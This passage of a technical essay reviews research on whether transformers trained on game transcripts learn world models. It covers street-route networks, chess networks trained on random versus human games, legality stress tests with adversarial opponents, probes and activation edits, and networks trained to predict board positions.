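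Probabilities might also end up near the threshold because the transcript names the destination. Given that destination, the "random" routes aren't uniform legal play. A walk that has to end at a distant intersection within 100 turns must mostly head towards it, so the correct probability of turning away can be very small. Beckmann and colleagues found that the network represents the direction of the destination. Removing that information left over 99% of its turns legal, but the share of routes that reached destinations 18 to 32 turns away fell from 94% to 23%.

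A network learns to separate states in an order similar to the repeated splitting used to find predictive states. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller random-route network through its training. After 3,000 updates, it correctly predicted the full set of legal turns at 98% of intersections, but only 22% of intersections were reliably identifiable from its activations. By the end of training, 99.6% were. The network first grouped intersections by their legal turns, which is all that a single prediction under uniform legal play requires, and only later distinguished the intersections within each group. Intersections with the same legal turns still had similar directions at the end. Many mistakes are therefore harmless, because a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is often legal at the right one too.

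### Changing the training objective

A different training objective might push a transformer to merge histories if next-turn training doesn't. Teoh and colleagues trained a network on the random routes to predict its own next final vector as well as the next turn. Its compression precision was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for an otherwise identical network with ordinary training. With detours at 75% of turns, 95% of its routes were valid, compared with 85% for the ordinary network.

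Both networks scored above the original 0.50, but on a different test. Teoh and colleagues used only pairs of intersections within 50 turns of each other, to avoid penalizing a network for poor long-range planning. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the original test on the same two networks, compression precision was 0.56 with the new objective and 0.52 without it. They also measured 0.52 for the original random-route network, which has 17 times as many weights but was trained for one pass over the data instead of six. The new objective helps a little, and most of the apparent progress comes from testing nearer destinations.

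In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) kept the shortest routes as training data and changed the training objective. Their networks predicted up to eight turns ahead, and some were also trained to match their own later activations. The best version raised compression precision from 0.108 to 0.143, but distinction recall stayed at about 0.2 under every objective. When detours occurred at 1% of turns, the share of successful routes rose only from 69% to 73%.

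The change was larger inside the networks, where the average similarity between final vectors for the same intersection and destination rose from 0.69 to 0.85. The recall scores can't show that no objective can make up for shortest-route data, since a perfect predictor of those routes would also score badly. The detour result is more informative. About two thirds of these routes would have no detour at a 1% rate, so even the best network still fails on most of the routes that do have one.

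## Chess networks tested away from familiar positions

In Othello and Manhattan, the networks trained on random data did better on almost every test. The largest comparison in chess seems to show the opposite, because networks trained on random games made illegal moves more often than networks trained on human ones. Part of that difference comes from the way the test works. (In this section a move is one player's turn, so White's move and Black's reply count as two.)

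### Legal moves, the board and the players' strength

Two earlier studies tested what a network can learn from human chess games alone. Toshniwal and colleagues trained one on 200,000 games, with each move written as a starting square and a destination. They gave it 51 to 100 moves of a new game and the starting square of the next move, and had it predict the destination. Its top prediction was legal 97.7% of the time. But when a piece had R legal destinations, only 85.6% of the network's R most probable squares were legal on average. Toshniwal and colleagues expected this gap because people play meaningful moves, not just any legal ones.

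The network probably kept track of the pieces. A version that saw occasional piece labels in training could locate a requested type of piece at least 99.6% of the time, but it scored 86.1% on the full list of legal destinations, hardly better than the original. A network can apparently track the pieces and still rank an illegal square above a legal blunder. This fits the earlier calculation that distinguishing illegal moves from legal blunders lowers the loss very little when the players are skilled.

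Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the Othello network trained on tournament games had seen too few of them. He trained chess networks on 16 million human games from Lichess, about 120 times as many. A linear probe on the larger network identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. That is about one wrong square in every four boards, whereas the probe on the tournament Othello network averaged about six per board. This supports his suspicion, although chess boards are also easier to work out.

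The same network had also learned something about the players' skill. Karvonen trained a probe on the network to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. The transcripts contain no ratings, so the network must have estimated skill from the moves. As the two-column game showed, predicting players of mixed strength exactly requires such an estimate.

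This estimate of player strength complicates any test on unfamiliar positions. When Karvonen started games with 20 random moves, the network's score against a weak setting of the chess engine Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. The strength probe classified 99.4% of these games as played by weak players. When Karvonen shifted the network's activations in the direction that separates strong players from weak ones, the score rose to 43.2%. So at least part of the fall happened because the network was predicting weak moves for players who seemed weak, not because it had lost track of the board.

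### Opponents that provoke illegal replies

Balogh and Jelasity directly compared training on random and skilled play, using networks of the same design, with 86 million weights, and six sets of games. In three sets, the players move at random. The other three are half a million high-quality human games, 8 million games in which Stockfish plays White against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from Lichess.

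They also used four training objectives. The first is ordinary next-token prediction. The second uses all the legal moves as the target instead of the move actually played. The other two each add a linear probe to one of these and train it together with the network, so that the network is also trained to make the board readable.

To test soundness, they had each network play Black from 1,000 openings of ten moves taken from its own training games. The network always plays its most probable move, and its opponent plays only legal moves. The network fails if it makes an illegal move or declares the game over when it isn't. The simplest opponent moves at random. With ordinary next-token training, the results against it were:

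| Training games | Legal moves on ordinary test games | Failed games against random moves |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 95.4% |
| 2 million random | 99.1% | 85.4% |
| 10 million random | 99.9% | 67.3% |
| 500,000 human | 96.4% | 82.3% |
| 8 million engine | 99.8% | 14.9% |
| 16 million human | 99.9% | 10.7% |

The network trained on 10 million random games and the one trained on 16 million human games look equally good on ordinary test games, but against random moves, the network trained on random games fails about six times as often. The amount of data can't account for this, because random games are longer, which brings the two sets close in size: 0.97 billion moves in the random games and 1.14 billion in the human games. In the matched pair of 500,000 games each, the random set contains more moves, yet the network trained on it still fails more often.

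A stronger opponent looks ahead by finding, for each of its legal moves, the illegal reply to which the network would assign the highest probability. It then plays the move for which that probability is highest. This opponent made the network trained on 10 million random games fail 97.2% of the time, and the one trained on 16 million human games between 38% and 39% of the time. None of the 24 networks was sound. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the experiment with a second transformer design, LLaMA, and the networks trained on human games again failed less often against random moves.

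### Why the top move favours skilled training

The theorem is about the whole next-token distribution, but soundness depends only on the largest entry in that distribution. These results can therefore be consistent with the theorem, even though they are the opposite of what we would expect if random games force a network to learn the rules.

Suppose a position has 30 legal moves and a network mistakenly gives an illegal move a probability of 0.05. If the network was trained on random games, it will spread the remaining 0.95 evenly, so each legal move gets about 0.03 and the illegal move has the highest probability. A network trained on skilled games might give 0.5 to an obvious recapture, so it could make the same mistake about the illegal move and its top prediction would still be legal.

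The earlier Othello example of an uncertain corner move showed the opposite bias, but it assumed that the network's probabilities correctly reflected its uncertainty. Trained networks also make errors in their probabilities, and when the correct probabilities are all small, a small error can change the top move.

Balogh and Jelasity didn't set out to measure this bias, but one of their checks bears on it. They repeated the games with networks that drew each symbol at random from their four most probable ones:

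| Training games | Failures with the top choice | Failures with the top four |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95.4% | 96.3% |
| 500,000 human | 82.3% | 95.4% |
| 10 million random | 67.3% | 70.3% |
| 16 million human | 10.7% | 24.6% |

In the matched pair, the gap shrinks from 13 percentage points to 1. The networks trained on human games had relied much more on their first choice. A large gap remains between the two big networks, so the bias explains only part of the difference.

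Game length also explains part of the gap. Against random moves, the network trained on 16 million human games plays for an average of 50 moves after the opening, and the one trained on 10 million random games plays for 107. The human-trained network probably checkmates its opponent early, which leaves it fewer chances to fail. Since each network makes half of the moves in its games, the failure rates are about 0.4% per reply for the human-trained network and 1.3% for the other, a ratio of three instead of six. In the matched pair, trained on half a million games each, the rates are about 2.5% per reply for skilled human games and 2.4% for random ones, so the two networks are equally reliable on this measure.

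### False endings

A network can also fail by ending the game too soon. In the matched pair, the network trained on random games did this in 25.1% of games, and the one trained on human games did it in 3.5%. If we count only illegal moves, the order of the pair reverses, with failure rates of 60.9% for the network trained on random games and 72.4% for the one trained on human games. The two large networks keep their order on this count, but the gap narrows to 9.3% against 4.9%.

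A wrong ending may be a good prediction for a network trained on human games. About 70% of the Lichess games stop before the rules end them, usually because a player resigns after a blunder. The network trained on these games fails 28.7% of the time when the opponent plays the network's own top-ranked move, and most of these failures are wrong endings. The test counts each wrong ending as a broken rule, even though many games in the training data stop the same way.

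Training on random games gives a clear advantage in recognising when a game has ended. Balogh and Jelasity used games that end in checkmate or stalemate and checked whether each network predicted the end after the last move and not before. The network trained on 10 million random games did so 68.1% of the time, compared with 31.2% for the Lichess network. Resignations can't be the main reason for the gap, because the network trained on engine games, which always continue until the rules end them, managed only 25.1%. To recognise checkmate or stalemate, a predictor has to establish that no legal move remains, which is closer to what the theorem requires than finding one safe move is.

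### Training on all the legal moves

Training a network on all the legal moves in each position shows it the moves that players avoid but not the positions they never reach, so it can separate the effect of missing moves from the effect of missing positions.

Training with the all-legal-moves target at first appears to do harm, because networks trained on random games have higher failure rates with it than with next-token training. Yet Balogh and Jelasity write that these networks are less robust with next-token training. The table shows both targets against random moves, with lengths given as the average number of moves after the opening.

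| Games and target | All failures | Illegal moves | Wrong endings | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random, next token | 95.4% | 60.9% | 25.1% | 79 |
| 500,000 random, all legal moves | 97.5% | 76.2% | 9.2% | 81 |
| 500,000 human, next token | 82.3% | 72.4% | 3.5% | 65 |
| 500,000 human, all legal moves | 99.4% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 49 |
| 10 million random, next token | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% | 107 |
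| 10 million random, all legal moves | 87.4% | 6.2% | 5.6% | 131 |
| 16 million human, next token | 10.7% | 4.9% | 2.4% | 50 |
| 16 million human, all legal moves | 91.4% | 15.1% | 1.6% | 132 |

The timing of the failures reconciles the text with the failure rates. No training game is longer than 150 moves. Many networks, especially the large ones trained on all the legal moves, play legally almost up to that limit and then collapse. They fail in more games, but they play more legal moves before failing.

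Balogh and Jelasity take the collapse as a sign that the networks don't use an abstract board independent of the game's length. It could also happen because networks of this type learn a separate vector for each place in the sequence, and training never adjusts the vectors for places that no game reaches. The LLaMA networks encode places differently, and some of them could keep making legal moves beyond move 150.

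The rates for the two kinds of failure in the table don't add up to the total, and Balogh and Jelasity don't explain why. The gap is largest where the games are longest. It is 75 percentage points for the Lichess network trained on all the legal moves, and less than one point for the network trained the same way on 500,000 human games, whose games seldom last long enough to reach the limit. So the breakdown probably omits most of the failures after move 150.

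If so, the all-legal-moves target helped the network trained on 10 million random games. The share of games in which it failed before the limit fell from about 26% to 12%, even though its games lasted longer. For the Lichess network, the share rose from about 7% to 17%, but this comparison is less fair. The next-token network favors winning moves, so its games end early. A network trained to spread its probability evenly over legal moves doesn't favor checkmate, so its games last longer and reach many more positions.

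This target lets us compare random and human games without the problem of legal moves that nobody plays. In the matched pair, the network trained on random positions lasts 81 moves, and the one trained on human positions lasts 49. The large networks last equally long, but the one trained on human positions, despite its larger training set, makes an illegal move in 15.1% of games, compared with 6.2% for the one trained on random positions. The remaining difference is an effect of coverage, which favours random games. The test adds to this effect because an opponent who moves at random leads the game into positions like those in the random training set.

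Networks trained on random games or on all the legal moves make most of their mistakes with king moves, while those trained on the large skilled sets with next-token prediction make most of theirs with pawn moves. Whether a king may move to a square depends on every enemy piece that might attack that square, so a network that is wrong about the position of one piece anywhere on the board can make an illegal king move.

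### Random openings

The main test starts each network in familiar territory, which may flatter the networks trained on human games. Balogh and Jelasity therefore gave the Lichess network random openings of different lengths. The table shows its failures against the opponent who moves at random and the one who looks ahead for illegal replies:

| Opening | Random moves | Looking ahead |
|---|---|---|
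| 10 moves from a training game | 10.7% | 38–39% |
| 20 random moves | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| 40 random moves | 36.0% | 78.5% |
| 60 random moves | 49.5% | 86.4% |

The network had seemed sound largely because its own good moves kept the game close to familiar positions, much as the shortest-route network in Manhattan worked until it met a detour. The rise may also have other causes. A 60-move opening brings the game nearer to the 150-move limit, and it can lead the network to predict weak play, as in Karvonen's experiment.

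Even the highest figure for random moves, 49.5%, is below the 67.3% of the network trained on 10 million random games. That network's openings were also random, because they came from its training set, but they were only ten moves long. Balogh and Jelasity don't report how it does after 60 random moves. Their 48 networks are available in Erasiel's *chess-models* repository, so anyone with a suitable computer could find out by giving every network the same openings and counting failures per reply.

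### Readable boards and illegal moves

If a network's predictions depend on the board that a probe can read, making that board more accurate should prevent illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity found little sign of this. When they trained the probe together with a next-token network, the probe's accuracy on the large sets rounded to 100%. Against random moves, the share of games lost to failures rose from 67.3% to 69.9% for the network trained on 10 million random games and fell from 10.7% to 7.5% for the one trained on Lichess games. Joint training helped more after 60 random moves, where it reduced the Lichess network's failure rate from 49.5% to 34.3%.

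They also built an opponent that chooses the legal move after which the probe misreads the board most badly. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, it drew an illegal reply in 54.1% of games, less often than random moves did. Most of these illegal replies were also illegal on the board that the probe read from the network's activations, and only 14.4% would have been legal there.

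Karvonen's results seem to contradict this. He chose a piece that his network was about to move and deleted it from the network's representation of the board, leaving the move list unchanged. Judged against a board missing that piece, the network's moves were legal about 41% of the time without the edit and 92% of the time with it, so its predictions depended on the representation.

Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, where the network turns its result into a prediction, while Karvonen edited earlier layers. He also edited one layer at a time in his smaller network. Editing a middle layer made 85.5% of the moves legal on the altered board, but editing the last layer made only 42.5% legal, hardly more than with no edit. A network can therefore use the board in its middle layers and still contain an accurate copy in its last layer that doesn't affect the next move. Training a probe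 on that copy would make the copy more accurate but wouldn't improve the moves.

Results from the ordinary probes, trained after the network, do not support the idea that random games make the board more readable. With next-token training, these probes identify 95.5% of squares for the network trained on 10 million random games and 97.0% for the one trained on Lichess games. In the matched pair, they identify 84.2% and 90.1%, respectively. However, each probe was tested on the kind of game its network was trained on, so the gap may arise because random positions are harder to read. Random games also last longer, and the probes identify pieces less accurately as a game goes on.

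### Learning the board directly

*Chess-World-Model* trains networks to predict positions instead of moves. The networks take the moves of 10 million human games as input and learn to output the complete position after each move, including the side to move, castling rights, en passant and two move counters. A prediction counts as exact only if all 75 labels are right. The study compares a transformer with three kinds of recurrent network in four sizes, and tests them on human games, random games cut to the same lengths, and random games played to the end.

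| Size of network (weights) | Human games | Random games of equal length |
|---|---|---|
| about 3 million | 26.7–52.0% | 12.4–26.5% |
| about 8 million | 74.4–99.1% | 39.1–88.4% |
| 17–21 million | 99.85–99.94% | 92.51–98.06% |
| 35–43 million | 99.95–99.99% | 96.60–99.03% |

Each range covers the four kinds of network. On human games, networks of the two largest sizes are almost perfect. Memory of the training games doesn't explain this, because the largest networks stay above 99.9% on positions that never occurred in training. On random games they make far more errors, though still few. Every move in the random test games occurs somewhere in the training data, so the difficulty comes from unfamiliar positions and move orders.

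Random games played to the end are much harder. They average 328 moves, compared with 69 for the human games, and the largest networks get only 61% to 81% of their positions exactly right. Between moves 400 and 420, the transformer gets 96% of the individual labels right but only 0.04% of whole positions. Not all of these errors involve the pieces. One recurrent network gets the whole board right in 87.4% of positions but both counters right in only 65.9%. *Tracking World States with Language Models* scores chess positions less strictly. It compares the legal moves on the predicted board with those on the true board, so an error counts for more if it changes which moves are legal.

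These experiments test whether a way of updating the board learned from human games transfers to random ones. They can't show what next-move prediction requires, because the networks are trained to predict the position itself rather than moves. The networks therefore need the whole state for a low loss whether the players are strong, weak or random. The labels also supply information about each position that a network trained only on transcripts has to infer from the moves.

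The networks also don't have to learn which moves are legal. The input gives each move's starting square and destination, so updating the board mostly means moving the piece on the first square to the second. In Chawla and colleagues' terms for games, the task requires the update rule U and very little of the validation rule V. Networks trained on human games evidently learn U well enough to apply it in most random positions of similar depth. The study doesn't include networks trained on random games, so it doesn't show whether those would transfer better to human games than networks trained on human games transfer to random ones.
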